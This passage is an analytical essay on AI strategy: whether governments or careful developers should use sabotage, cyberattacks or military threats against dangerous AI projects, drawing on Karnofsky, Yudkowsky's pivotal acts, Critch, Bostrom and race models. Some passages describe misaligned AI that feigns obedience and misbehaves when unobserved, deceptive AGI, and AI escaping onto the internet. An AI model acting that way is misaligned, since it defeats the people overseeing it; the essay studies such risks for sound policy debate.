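# If dangerous AI developers pull ahead: would safer developers and governments have to intervene drastically?

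## The scenario and the claim

Companies and governments that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) differ in how hard they try to prevent a catastrophe. One question in AI strategy is what the careful ones should do if the others get ahead. In 2022, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy who joined the AI company Anthropic in 2025, proposed that careful developers rely as far as they can on safety research, security, agreements with rivals and defensive uses of their own AI. If those measures cannot contain the systems that others are about to deploy, for instance because dangerous developers have put in more resources and pulled ahead, he argued that governments should suppress the dangerous projects, with cyberattacks or military threats if necessary.

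The claim is conditional. Karnofsky did not predict that dangerous developers would pull ahead, and in 2022 he doubted that drastic government action would do any good yet.

In this debate, a dangerous developer is a company or state likely to deploy a catastrophic AI system, carelessly or deliberately. A careful developer makes major efforts to prevent catastrophe. They differ by degree, and a careful developer can still build an unsafe system. Suppose a careful company starts with a 10% chance of building a safe system and a careless one with a 4% chance. If the careful company tests its finished system and the tests go badly, it may put the chance that the system is safe below 4%, and it would then have reason to prefer its rival's system.

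### Action risk and inaction risk

Karnofsky (2022), in *How might we align transformative AI if it’s developed very soon?*, imagines a large AI company called Magma that expects to build transformative AI within a year, meaning, roughly, AI that could automate the work of advancing science and technology. Magma has more than six months but less than two years before anyone else has much chance of deploying something similar. The world around it looks much like today's.

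Magma trains its systems by rewarding behaviour that looks good to a human or automated supervisor. This may teach a system to do what its developers want, or to look obedient while it pursues some other goal and misbehave only when nobody could stop it. Researchers call a system with unintended goals misaligned. Either kind of system could behave well in tests, so Magma cannot simply test its system and trust the result.

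Magma therefore faces two risks. Action risk is the risk that Magma causes a catastrophe by deploying its own system, and inaction risk is the risk that someone else causes one because Magma held back. A company that refuses to build dangerous AI brings its action risk close to zero, but it may let a less careful developer take the lead. Karnofsky compared the situation to a race through a minefield in which a single mine can endanger all the runners. Careful developers have to move slowly enough to avoid setting off a mine but fast enough that nobody else's AI can overpower them.

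In a July 2025 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, Karnofsky argued that many developers do not believe in the risks or do not mind them, and would welcome Anthropic's withdrawal as a better chance to win. If every developer instead privately wished to slow down, an agreement could remove most of the inaction risk. He conceded that progress would slow a little if everyone who shares his worries left the field. He also has a large financial stake in Anthropic, which his wife co-founded and where she is president, and his argument favours companies that stay in the race. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* reports that Anthropic has since defended its revised safety policy of February 2026 partly with this reasoning, saying that less responsible developers could take the lead if it slowed down alone.

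### How careful developers are supposed to stay in control

In his analysis of the deployment problem (when and how to deploy powerful AI while others may be close behind), Karnofsky adds another invented organisation, IAIA. This international AI agency, modelled loosely on the International Atomic Energy Agency, tracks AI projects and acts against dangerous ones. It could be anything from a private non-profit to a body with treaty powers. Its main asset is that governments see its recommendations as expert and usually follow them.

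The scenario has three phases. Phase 1 lasts until somebody has an AI system that is both transformative and reliably aligned, meaning that it does what its developers intend. During this phase, Magma works mainly on alignment. It also protects its model weights, the learned numbers that anyone could copy to obtain the system. It seeks deals with competitors, including mergers, to ease the pressure to race, and it publishes evidence about the danger. IAIA monitors the major projects and presses them to test and secure their systems. Both share information selectively, because methods for making AI more powerful should go only to developers who will use them carefully, while methods for making it safer can go to everyone.

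Phase 2 begins once Magma has such a system while others could still deploy dangerous ones. Magma's AI finds and patches security holes before a hostile system can exploit them, watches for dangerous activity, and competes for the money and customers that a dangerous system would need to gain influence. It also researches how to align its successors, so that the careful side can keep its advantage through several generations of AI. IAIA uses the same technology to check who is complying with the rules, and states that refuse inspection may lose access to the best products.

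In phase 3, the risk from misaligned AI is very low everywhere. The main danger comes from people who would use obedient AI to seize power.

Karnofsky assumes throughout that Magma and IAIA both mean well, act competently and trust each other. He calls this a rosy setup, and it removes much of the difficulty. In practice, a company or state that declares a rival dangerous stands to gain commercially or militarily from that judgment.

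### Why the hope may fail

The plan depends on containment, which means that careful developers together must be able to stop dangerous deployments, or at least stop the deployed systems from causing a catastrophe. Karnofsky writes that the safe systems, along with the people and resources behind them, must be at least as powerful in total as the less safe ones. He gives three reasons why containment might fail.

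One technical possibility is that alignment methods that work on the first powerful systems will stop working on stronger ones. Careful developers would then have to hold back their best systems or accept growing action risk, and they could lose their lead either way.

Another is an unfavourable offence-defence balance, which is the amount of defensive effort needed to contain a given amount of harmful effort. Karnofsky wrote no formula for this, but an inequality makes the dependence plain. Let *S* be the resources behind safe systems, *D* the resources behind dangerous ones, and *k* the units of defence needed to contain one unit of harm. Containment holds as long as

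*S* ≥ *k* × *D*.

If *k* is 1, containment fails when dangerous developers overtake careful ones in resources. If *k* is 5, it fails as soon as dangerous developers have more than a fifth of careful developers' resources. If *k* is below 1, careful developers could fall somewhat behind and still contain them. If *k* is very large, almost any dangerous deployment ends in disaster, and the only remedy is to prevent nearly all of them.

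Nobody has measured *k* for advanced AI. Karnofsky considers a very bad balance plausible but not the most likely case. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he suggested that the good side has historically tended to win when it held 90% of the resources. That would put *k* below 9 if the history of human conflict carries over to AI, which is a large assumption.

The remaining reason, and the one at issue here, is that dangerous developers put more resources into AI and pull ahead. *D* grows until *S* cannot match it, whatever the balance. A head start offers limited protection because AI resources grow quickly. Carl Shulman, a researcher whose conversations with Karnofsky informed the analysis, pointed out that when effective computing power grows fourfold or more each year, a developer with a sixteenth of the leader's resources can produce the same danger in one to two years. Fourfold annual growth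 multiplies computing power by sixteen in two years.

### The drastic measures

Karnofsky's drastic measures can come in phase 1 or phase 2, whenever Magma or IAIA concludes that someone must suppress dangerous AI worldwide and that ordinary measures will not be enough. IAIA would then recommend, or order if it has the authority, that governments suppress AI development or deployment "by any means necessary". He includes credible threats of military intervention and cyberattacks among the means. He cites as precedents nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and chlorofluorocarbons, the gases that damage the ozone layer. These precedents differ a good deal, since states phased out chlorofluorocarbons by treaty, without threatening military force.

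Governments would do the coercing, while Magma would argue for intervention and supply technology, such as AI for surveillance or weapons, that could help governments and IAIA enforce a ban. Karnofsky warns that even asking a government to intervene is risky, because once it hears how powerful the new systems are, it may decide to deploy the most advanced AI it can before its rivals do. He therefore wants people with established relationships to approach governments.

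As what he calls a true last resort, Magma and IAIA might advocate deploying a system that carries a real risk of catastrophe, on the reasoning that other developers will otherwise deploy something worse. He sets a high bar for this decision because whoever makes it will be biased towards acting first. Unlike coercion, which reduces inaction risk by stopping a rival, deploying such a system reduces it by accepting more action risk.

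### Reckless or malicious, company or state

Karnofsky's scenario is mostly about reckless developers, who would cause a catastrophe without meaning to. Evidence can change a reckless developer's mind. Such a developer may also adopt safety techniques that take little money or effort, because it doesn't want to lose control of its own system. A malicious developer wants AI in order to harm or dominate others. Better alignment may make this developer more dangerous, because its AI would follow its orders more reliably. Proof that AI is powerful is unlikely to deter it. The milder measures that remain useful against malicious developers are mainly those that deny them chips, stolen models and easy targets.

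Whether the developer is a company or a state matters just as much. A government can use police and courts to close a company on its own territory. If the company is in another country, that country's government must agree or be coerced. If the developer is a state, perhaps one with nuclear weapons, no higher authority can order it to stop. The claim about dangerous developers covers both a reckless company at home and a malicious state abroad, but intervening against the state could start a war.

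### From mild to drastic

Responses form a ladder. Milder measures stop short of coercing a rival's project, while drastic intervention forces it to stop.

| Response | Examples | Who could take it |
|---|---|---|
| Precautions of one's own | Alignment research, protection of model weights | Any careful developer |
| Cooperation and defence | Deals between companies, shared safety methods, AI that patches software | Developers and governments |
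| Regulation | Licences for large training runs, bans on AI that improves itself | The developer's own government |
| Denial of inputs | Export controls, a halt to production of new AI chips | States that control the chip supply |
| Forced shutdown | Closure of a company or data centre | The government with jurisdiction |
| Covert coercion | Secret sabotage of a project | A state with capable intelligence services |
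| Open coercion | Cyberattack, military threat, physical attack | A state prepared for retaliation |

Many possible interventions fall between voluntary caution and force. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) covers licensing based on computing power, mandatory safety justifications and a moratorium on cutting-edge chips. According to the paper, rival states could easily verify the moratorium for themselves, and it might delay dangerous AI by decades if much of the necessary hardware does not yet exist.

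The most drastic interventions come from proposals for deterrence. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), states threaten to disable any rival's bid for AI dominance, first through covert sabotage, then through open cyberattacks, and finally through physical attacks. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) doubts that this order will hold, because AI projects may use AI to fix their software flaws and monitor their staff and buildings. If they become resistant to hacking and sabotage, only the threat of a missile strike remains, a situation the paper considers dangerously unstable. A government could then have to choose between regulation, which it cannot impose abroad, and an act of war.

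### What the claim needs

For the claim to justify drastic intervention in a real case, six things must hold.

1. **A dangerous developer overtakes.** It gains more resources than careful developers and comes close to deploying a dangerous system.
2. **Its lead makes catastrophe likely.** Its systems must really be dangerous, and the offence-defence balance must prevent others from containing them.
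3. **Milder measures fail.** Persuasion, agreements, regulation, export controls and defensive AI must all fall short, even together.
4. **Drastic action would work at a tolerable cost.** It must stop or long delay the project, without a war or a backlash as bad as the danger it removes.
5. **Someone has the power and authority to take it.** A government must be capable of acting, willing to act, and able to claim some right to do so.
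6. **There is time.** The government must recognise the danger, decide and act before the system is beyond recall.

The first three steps establish a need, and the last three establish that somebody can meet it. Both halves are necessary, because an emergency in which no available action works would not make a bad action right. Even if each step is plausible, all six may be unlikely to hold together. If each step had an 80% chance of holding given those before it, the chance of all six holding would be about 26%.

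Governments that wait for proof that milder measures have failed lose time, and may also lose the power to act. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) examines how they could lose the ability to restrain AI. Training a frontier model, one of the most capable at a given time, may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, which fill large and visible data centres. Running the finished model takes only a few chips. The weights of the leading openly available models take up about a terabyte, so anyone who has them can copy them onto an ordinary disk. A government that acts before training can watch a small number of sites, but one that acts afterwards has to find every copy. Even a rival that had deleted its model might be unable to prove it.

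Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks some losses of control can be reversed, such as those caused by AI companies' political influence or a state's refusal to admit inspectors. He thinks others are almost impossible to reverse, including the release of a catastrophically dangerous model and the discovery of more efficient training methods. He cites estimates that the computing power needed for a given capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Other things being equal, a training run that needs 10,000 chips today would need ten in a little over six years at the slowest rate, or in about 20 months at the fastest. This wide range supports his warning that governments may not recognise the point of no return when they reach it, but it also means that nobody can show the point is near.

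Each kind of evidence addresses only some of these steps. Measurements of who leads, and of how much care each developer takes, help in judging whether a dangerous developer is overtaking safer ones. Formal models of races help identify when a lead makes catastrophe more likely and when waiting is worse than acting. Strategic studies and the history of attacks on nuclear programmes provide evidence on whether coercion works and what harm it does, while simulation games give some idea of whether officials would use their authority in time. The conduct of developers and governments since 2022 is the most direct evidence on the milder measures, because many of them are now in use.

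## When drastic action would be justified, and when to take it

A government that considers stopping a rival's AI project by force has to weigh the catastrophe the project may cause against the harm the intervention may do, and it will be unsure of both. Decision analysis shows how to combine estimates of the two and how wrong each can be before the right choice changes, but it cannot supply the estimates.

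### A rule for intervention

Count the loss from an AI catastrophe as 1, and measure every other loss as a share of it. Four numbers then describe the choice:

- *p* is the risk of catastrophe that remains after the best milder measures.
- *s* is the chance that intervention stops a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened.
- *q* is the chance that intervention itself causes a comparable catastrophe, such as a nuclear war.
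- *c* is everything else that intervention costs, including deaths in a limited conflict and the lost benefits of AI.

If the government holds back, the expected loss is *p*. If it intervenes, it may cause a catastrophe itself, with probability *q*. If it does not, the rival's project may still cause one, with probability *p*(1 − *s*). Adding the other costs, and assuming that the two dangers are independent, the expected loss from intervening is

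*q* + (1 − *q*) × *p*(1 − *s*) + *c*.

Intervention is the better choice when this sum is smaller than *p*. Collecting the terms in *p* gives the rule: intervene when

*p*(*s* + *q* − *sq*) > *q* + *c*.

When *q* is small, the rule is approximately *ps* > *q* + *c*, which means the risk that intervention removes must exceed the risk and cost it adds.

Suppose that a 10% risk of catastrophe remains after the best milder measures, and that intervention has a 50% chance of removing it. Intervention also carries a 2% chance of causing a comparable catastrophe, and its other harms are as bad as a further 1% chance of one. The left side of the rule is then 0.10 × 0.51 = 0.051 and the right side is 0.03, so the government should intervene. If the remaining risk is only 5%, the left side falls to 0.0255 and the government should not intervene. The two sides are equal at a risk of about 5.9%. These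 numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured any of them for a real AI project. Halving the risk reverses the decision in this example, and expert estimates of the risk from AI differ by far more than a factor of two.

*p* is the risk that remains after milder measures, so a government that has not tried them will overstate the case for force. In the example, an agreement or export controls that cut the risk from 10% to 5% would remove the case for intervention.

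The rule also has to be applied to each option separately. For example, a covert sabotage operation might have a 20% chance of success, a 0.2% chance of causing a catastrophe and other harms counted as a further 0.2%. If the remaining risk is 5%, this operation passes the test because its expected benefit (about 0.010) exceeds its expected harm (0.004), although the stronger intervention fails. So even if some drastic action is necessary, it may not have to be the most drastic one.

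Of the four numbers, *s* may be the hardest to judge. An attack that delays a project by two years counts as a success only if somebody uses that time to make AI safer or reach an agreement, or if the developer gives up. The rule also assumes that the rival's behaviour is fixed, but a real rival may speed up or hide its project once it expects an attack. Researchers try to capture this reaction in formal models of races.

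### Acting now or waiting

A government can often wait a few months and then reassess. By then it may know more about how dangerous the rival project is, but the project may also be harder to stop.

Keep the earlier values for the intervention, and suppose that the remaining risk is either 19% or 1%, with equal chance. The average is still 10%. Waiting reveals the true figure, and no catastrophe happens meanwhile. A government that acts at once gains 0.051 − 0.03 = 0.021 on average. A government that waits will intervene only if the risk turns out to be 19%, because at 1% the intervention would do more harm than good. If *s′* is the chance of success after the delay, the expected gain from waiting is

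½ × [0.19(0.02 + 0.98*s′*) − 0.03].

This is larger than 0.021, the value of acting at once, only if *s′* is above about 0.37. If the chance of success stays at 0.5, waiting is worth about 0.033, which is over 50% more than acting at once. If it drops to 0.3, waiting is worth only 0.015. So waiting for full knowledge of the danger is better only if the government loses no more than about a quarter of its original chance of success.

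The example makes waiting look better than it would be in practice, because real evidence is imperfect and the danger continues while governments study it. Each less generous assumption, made on its own, raises the threshold.

| Change to the example | Chance of success needed after the delay |
|---|---|
| None | 0.37 |
| A tenth of the rival's risk falls within the waiting period | 0.41 |
| The evidence points the right way only four times in five | 0.46 |
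| The chance that intervention causes a catastrophe rises from 2% to 5% | 0.51 |

Under the last assumption, waiting is worse than acting now even if the project becomes no harder to stop. A rival that grows stronger during the delay may be able to retaliate more severely, and that risk alone can outweigh the value of better information.

Waiting is even harder when a rival may not wait. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2019) illustrates this with an altered history of the Manhattan Project. In 1942, the physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, but calculations showed that it would not. Bostrom imagines that the calculations had instead left a 1% chance of destroying all life, and that settling the question would have taken ten more years. The project's leaders would have wanted everyone to wait that long, but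 they would also have feared that Hitler would not stop for a 1% risk, and might have tested the bomb for that reason. Bostrom notes that a race to build superintelligent machines could put a leading developer in the same position.

Bostrom also doubts that governments can rely on acting once a danger is obvious. They need time to explain why an agreement is necessary, negotiate it and set up institutions to enforce it, and a few holdout states can delay progress for decades. Both superpowers accepted throughout the Cold War that nuclear weapons might annihilate them, yet decades of effort produced only limited disarmament. There could be little time between when everyone sees a danger and when protection must be in place, and he points out that protection could even be needed before everyone sees the danger.

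### What shortens the time available

The faster a rival is progressing, the more of the remaining time to act each month of waiting uses up. If the rival needs five years to build a dangerous system, a six-month investigation takes a tenth of that time. If it needs eight months, the same investigation leaves only two, and the government may still have to assemble allies and prepare an operation.

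Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors with little or no human involvement, could make this much worse. The most informative evidence about the rival's system might appear only a few weeks before the system becomes too capable to stop. The same AI could also strengthen the project's defences against sabotage. Waiting would then yield most of its information only when it was too late to intervene.

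Secrecy also reduces the value of waiting. A government learns a good deal by watching a developer that publishes test results and admits inspectors, but it may learn almost nothing from six more months of watching a hidden project. Secrecy also makes acting at once riskier, because a government that can't see the project may attack the wrong site or misjudge the project's purpose. Gathering better intelligence may be more valuable than either attacking early or waiting passively.

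Theft of model weights can make the chance of a successful intervention fall suddenly instead of gradually. Once thieves have copied the weights, shutting down the original developer is no longer enough, and the government faces the search that Barnett describes. An otherwise careful developer with poor security can cause the same problem, since thieves may steal its model.

Other developments make waiting more attractive. Export controls may slow the rival, which lowers *p*. Allies may join an agreement and make retaliation less likely, which lowers *q*. A government can also prepare to intervene, for instance by locating data centres and agreeing who may order a shutdown. Preparation keeps *s′* high, so the government can wait longer.

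### The argument for a pivotal act

Some researchers expect governments to be too slow however well they prepare, and conclude that the first careful group with sufficiently powerful AI should stop the other developers itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, uses the term "pivotal act" for a single step large enough to prevent anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. He explains the reasoning in *AGI Ruin* (2022). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with a range of abilities at least roughly as broad as a human's.

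His argument starts from the fact that AI chips are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better algorithms. He expects that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. Even if all the powerful developers hold back, weaker ones will eventually reach the same point. Restraint therefore only delays the danger, unless progress in both hardware and software stops completely worldwide.

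If a careful group builds an AI that is safe only because it is weak, that AI will not stop a careless developer from building a dangerous one six months later. Yudkowsky concludes that while only a few groups have AGI, one of them must use it to do something that stops all the rest. His usual example is an AI that burns all GPUs, the chips used to train and run most AI systems. He does not advocate doing this, but uses it as a slight overestimate of how powerful the AI would have to be.

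Yudkowsky also denies that there is a "weak" pivotal act, one that an ordinary, safe system could carry out. If such a system could end the danger, he argues, people could probably do the job now without AI. Any system able to stop every other AI project in the world is powerful enough to cause a catastrophe if its goals are wrong. He compares it to a nuclear core that stays safe only as long as its engineers actively maintain the right conditions. The AI's builders would also have to get it right the first time, because they could not survive a serious failure.

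The decision rule shows why someone with his view of the danger would accept such a gamble. Yudkowsky thinks current methods make a catastrophe nearly certain, and he writes that he would accept a powerful AGI with a less than 50% chance of killing over a billion people. If *p* is 0.95, with *s* still at 0.5 and *c* at 0.01, intervention passes the test even if it has an 88% chance of causing a comparable catastrophe itself. At a *p* of 0.10, the same intervention fails once that chance exceeds about 4%. Much of the disagreement about pivotal acts therefore comes from different estimates of how likely catastrophe is without one.

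The argument also depends on the offence-defence balance. Yudkowsky assumes that the first safe AGI cannot contain the dangerous systems that others build later. If it can, its owners do not need to stop every other project.

Even then, the group would have to carry out its plan. An AI might quickly think of a way to disable the world's chips, but putting it into practice could require new factories, equipment and months of testing. During that time, the government of the group's country might discover the plan and seize the AI for its own purposes.

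### Who should do the stopping

Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, objects in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022) to plans in which an AI company forcibly shuts down all its competitors, such as by hacking them and destroying their data, sending small robots to destroy their hardware, or threatening them until they close. Critch agrees that AGI could cause human extinction, and that if the world lets other projects continue after the first safe one, somebody will probably build an unsafe AGI eventually. But he denies that this makes it the first group's job to attack the others.

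A company that has or nearly has AGI can show influential outsiders what its systems can do. People who had dismissed the danger may then help regulate it. He thinks advocates of pivotal acts overlook this because they assume technologists have to do everything themselves, by force and at the last minute.

Critch also argues that the plan does harm long before anyone carries it out. A company that intends to attack its competitors will find it hard to cooperate with them in good faith. Its staff may come to distrust colleagues who sound too friendly to outsiders. Employees who leave will spread word of the plan, and competitors who hear it will race harder, partly because they fear for their physical safety. If the company obtains a powerful AI, it will feel pressure to use it before anyone can stop it, and may act rashly. In the decision rule, intending to intervene therefore raises *p*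 even if the intervention never happens.

Critch supports developing ways to destroy AI hardware in an emergency, such as an AGI escaping onto the internet or an irresponsible nation building one unsafely. One example is a non-nuclear electromagnetic pulse, which would do less damage to everything nearby than explosives. But he thinks AGI companies should not plan and build such weapons, and that using an AGI to carry out the attack adds the risk that the AGI is deceptive. His sequel, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), recommends spreading the work over many acts by many people and institutions. This takes more coordination, but he thinks it may be more practical and involve less extreme risks.

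In the comments on Critch's first essay, defenders of pivotal acts replied that he had misread their reasoning. They assume that technologists must act alone because they doubt that anyone can persuade governments to act, not because they have forgotten about governments. One wrote that "Humanity should do X" is not a plan, and that assigning the task to the United Nations does little good if nobody can make it care. Another thought that most supporters would give a pivotal act a low chance of success and regulation an even lower one. A third said that the less political ability a group has, the more technical ability it needs, and vice versa.

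Critch had no data to support his predictions about how companies and their competitors would behave, and the defenders had equally little evidence that governments would ignore a convincing demonstration. But the defenders' reply has a further weakness that Critch's argument does not, because if no government can recognise the danger even after seeing what AGI can do, outsiders will also be unable to tell a careful company's pivotal act from an attempt to seize power, and they may fight it. Yudkowsky himself publicly called in 2023 for governments to track AI chips and prevent the largest training runs, which would make states responsible for stopping dangerous projects.

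### The unilateralist's curse

Moving the decision from companies to governments does not settle who should make it, because several governments may each be able to act alone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show that this is dangerous even if all of them want only the common good. Each has to estimate whether the action would do more good than harm. Some will wrongly conclude that it would, and the action happens even if only one of them makes that mistake.

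If each of *N* actors has an independent chance *e* of wrongly deciding to act, the chance that at least one acts is

1 − (1 − *e*)ᴺ.

For the earlier intervention, suppose the remaining risk is really 5%, below the break-even point of 5.9%, so that intervening would be a mistake. Five governments could each sabotage the project, and each does so if its own estimate of the risk exceeds 5.9%. Their estimates are right on average, but the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of two percentage points. Each government then has about a 33% chance of intervening by mistake, and the chance that at least one does is about 86%.

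A plainly harmful action can go ahead in the same way. Bostrom and colleagues consider an action whose harm is as large as the typical error in judging its value. A single actor would wrongly take it about 16% of the time, but with four independent actors, the chance that at least one takes it rises to about half. The problem has the same structure as the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be the one who overestimated the prize. Armstrong observes in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (2016) that everyone else at the auction thought the prize was worth less.

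One remedy is for each actor to ask what it should believe if it turns out to be the only one in favour. Bostrom and colleagues calculate what this implies in a model where the true value of acting and the errors in estimating it vary equally. If only one actor is able to act, it should proceed whenever its estimate is positive. If two are able to, each should proceed only if its estimate is at least 0.54 standard deviations of the error, and with four, the threshold rises to a full standard deviation. This remedy requires no communication, so it could restrain even states that plan sabotage in secret. But each state would need to know roughly how many others could act, and to doubt its own judgement when the stakes seem highest.

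Actors who can consult one another could pool their evidence or vote. In the example with five governments, a majority would wrongly favour the intervention only about 20% of the time. Giving every government a veto would nearly eliminate this mistake but could also block a worthwhile intervention. If the true risk were 7%, the intervention would be worthwhile, yet all five governments would agree to it only about 18% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues treat such vetoes as the same curse in reverse and cite the United Nations Security Council as an example.

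Deciding who should vote is also difficult. If only those able to act can vote, the vote leaves out everyone who thought the capability too dangerous to develop. This would matter in AI because a developer that chose to build a very powerful system is probably already optimistic about what it can safely do with it.

Voting also gives little protection against errors that the voters share. Karnofsky warns that an actor may naturally think the world is better off if it acts first, and governments could share this bias. If it added one percentage point to every government's estimate in the first example, the chance that at least one of the five intervenes by mistake would rise from 86% to about 98%, and the chance that a majority mistakenly favours intervention would rise from 20% to about 54%.

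The case against acting alone has critics. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that people already face strong pressure to conform and that lone dissenters have often done great good. It mentions Harriet Tubman, who led people out of slavery, and Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged doctors to wash their hands. Bostrom and colleagues concede that their principle might not have improved history on balance. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War even though most of his peers with access to them presumably opposed a leak.

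These examples support unilateral dissent more than they support a unilateral attack on an AI project. Tubman and Semmelweis defied authority without imposing an irreversible decision on the whole world, and others could judge the results and respond. If an attack started a war, others would not have that chance. Even according to the essay, some areas, such as sharing weapons technology, call for particular caution. Its point about conformity still applies to whistleblowers inside AI companies, who may have to act alone to warn anyone.

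### Preparing powers in advance

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis provides the strongest general case for giving governments preventive powers before a specific threat appears. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. The balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (moderately harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom attributes the fact that humanity has not yet drawn one to luck rather than wise policy.

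Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological progress will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing even the most destructive crimes, and the world cannot reliably solve its gravest coordination problems. People and states also have many different motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so greatly harmed them too. Devastation here means that at least 15% of the world's population dies, or that world economic output falls by more than half for over a decade.

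Bostrom distinguishes several ways this could happen, and dangerous AI developers could fit more than one. If many people could easily cause mass destruction, as in his thought experiment about nuclear bombs made from glass, metal and a battery, a few malicious people would be enough. A few powerful actors might also have strong incentives to take a destructive risk, as developers in a race might. Or a technology may carry a hidden danger that even well-coordinated, well-meaning developers fail to notice. Surveillance within states helps mainly against malicious individuals, while a race between states requires an authority that can restrain the states themselves.

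Bostrom concludes that a general ability to protect civilisation would require both extremely effective preventive policing and strong global governance. Under his hypothesis, a single dominant superpower able to impose protective measures on everyone else in a dire emergency would be enough. This is close to the drastic intervention in Karnofsky's scenario. Bostrom also argues for developing these capabilities early, because a surveillance system would take years to build, while a threat might leave only days to respond. Governments could build the system and leave most of it unused until an emergency.

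Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, and he does not claim that the benefits of such powers outweigh their dangers. Surveillance could help despots crush opposition, and a world government captured by a bad ideology might never let anyone try an alternative. Even a system kept on standby would make tyranny easier, whether or not its builders meant to use it that way. The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world increasingly vulnerable in the way Bostrom describes, and warns of the drawbacks of relying too much on governance.

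The timing example gives a rough idea of how much prepared powers could be worth. Suppose that without preparation, the chance of stopping the rival falls from 0.5 to 0.3 while the government waits. The government then does best to act at once, for a gain equal to 2.1% of the loss from a catastrophe. If preparation keeps the chance at 0.5, the government can wait, and the gain rises to 3.3%. Preparation is therefore worth about 1.2% of that loss. If it also raised the chance of permanent worldwide tyranny by two percentage points, and such a tyranny were as bad as the catastrophe, it would do more harm than good.

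Governments may be able to prepare far narrower powers for AI than the ones Bostrom describes. As long as only large data centres can train a dangerous system, inspectors don't need to monitor people's private lives. If smaller facilities become able to train one, or if dangerous model weights spread, governments will have to watch many more people to achieve the same protection.

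## What formal models of races and preventive war show

The decision rule for intervention took the rival's behaviour as fixed. In game theory, each side's best choice depends on what the other side does. Game theorists look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player could do better by changing only their own choice. Most models of an AI race let the players choose only between speed and caution, or between racing and holding back. The theory of preventive war adds the option of attacking.

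### How a race erodes safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and *μ* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

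A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. At an enmity of 0, it does not mind who wins, and at an enmity of 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A high *μ* means skill matters much more than cutting corners.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. All *n* teams then choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *se* to it, so it gains *εse*/*μ*. It also takes an extra risk of disaster whenever it wins, which costs it *ε*/*n*. The teams stop cutting corners when the gain equals the cost, at

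*s* = *μ*/(*en*),

or at complete safety if *μ* is at least *en*.

If all the teams can see one another's capabilities, the most capable team always wins, but its safety depends on its lead over the second team. The second team could overtake it by taking fewer precautions, but the extra risk isn't worth it as long as the leader's safety level is no higher than its lead divided by the level of enmity, *e*. At full enmity (*e* = 1), a leader with a lead of 0.3 can therefore maintain a safety level of only 0.3, which means a 70% risk of disaster. If enmity falls to 0.5, the same lead allows a safety level of 0.6.

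The formulas in the paper give these risks of disaster for a few simple cases:

| Case | Teams know nothing | Each knows only its own capability | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1, *μ* = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Three teams, *e* = 1, *μ* = 2 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5, *μ* = 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, *e* = 1, *μ* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |

Information raises the risk because teams can use it to judge when cutting corners would help them win. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks if that capability is low. If all teams know each other's capabilities, even a very capable leader takes risks when it sees a rival close behind. There are exceptions. Full information can be safer than private information when both enmity and *μ* are low. Adding teams can reduce the risk when *μ* is high and teams know only their own capability,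 because the winner is less likely to be a weak team.

Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust, sharing technology and merging projects. Closing a rival by force would also reduce the number of teams, but it could raise the overall risk if it frightened the remaining teams and made them more hostile. In the model, three teams with full information, *μ* = 2 and an enmity of 0.5 face a 32% risk of disaster. A friendly merger that leaves two teams lowers the risk to 23%. If a forced closure leaves two teams but raises their enmity to 1, the risk rises to 42%.

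The result depends on the assumption that precautions slow teams down. If they did not, competition would do no harm. Teams in the model cannot stop one another or make agreements, so it shows how they can be driven to race and why they would benefit from cooperating, but it cannot show that anyone must intervene.

### When a leader waits and a laggard gambles

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe 2022), a preliminary paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), models a race that unfolds over time. Two states learn about a risky technology, and in each period both have the same chance of advancing from one level of knowledge to the next. At the third level, the technology is completely safe. Before then, a state can wait or deploy the most powerful version it can build. At the second level, it can also deploy a weaker version that it understands better. More powerful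 versions are more likely to win the race, but also more likely to cause a disaster, which lowers each side's payoff by 1. Losing the race lowers a state's payoff by *e*, which is always less than 1, so both sides would rather lose than suffer a disaster.

If both states are at the second level and both wait, each has a 50% chance of losing in the end, at an expected cost of *e*/2. Suppose that one of them tries the weaker version early. With probability *a*, this ends the race, either by victory or by disaster, and *δ* is the probability of disaster. The gamble pays if

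*a* × *e*/2 > *δ*.

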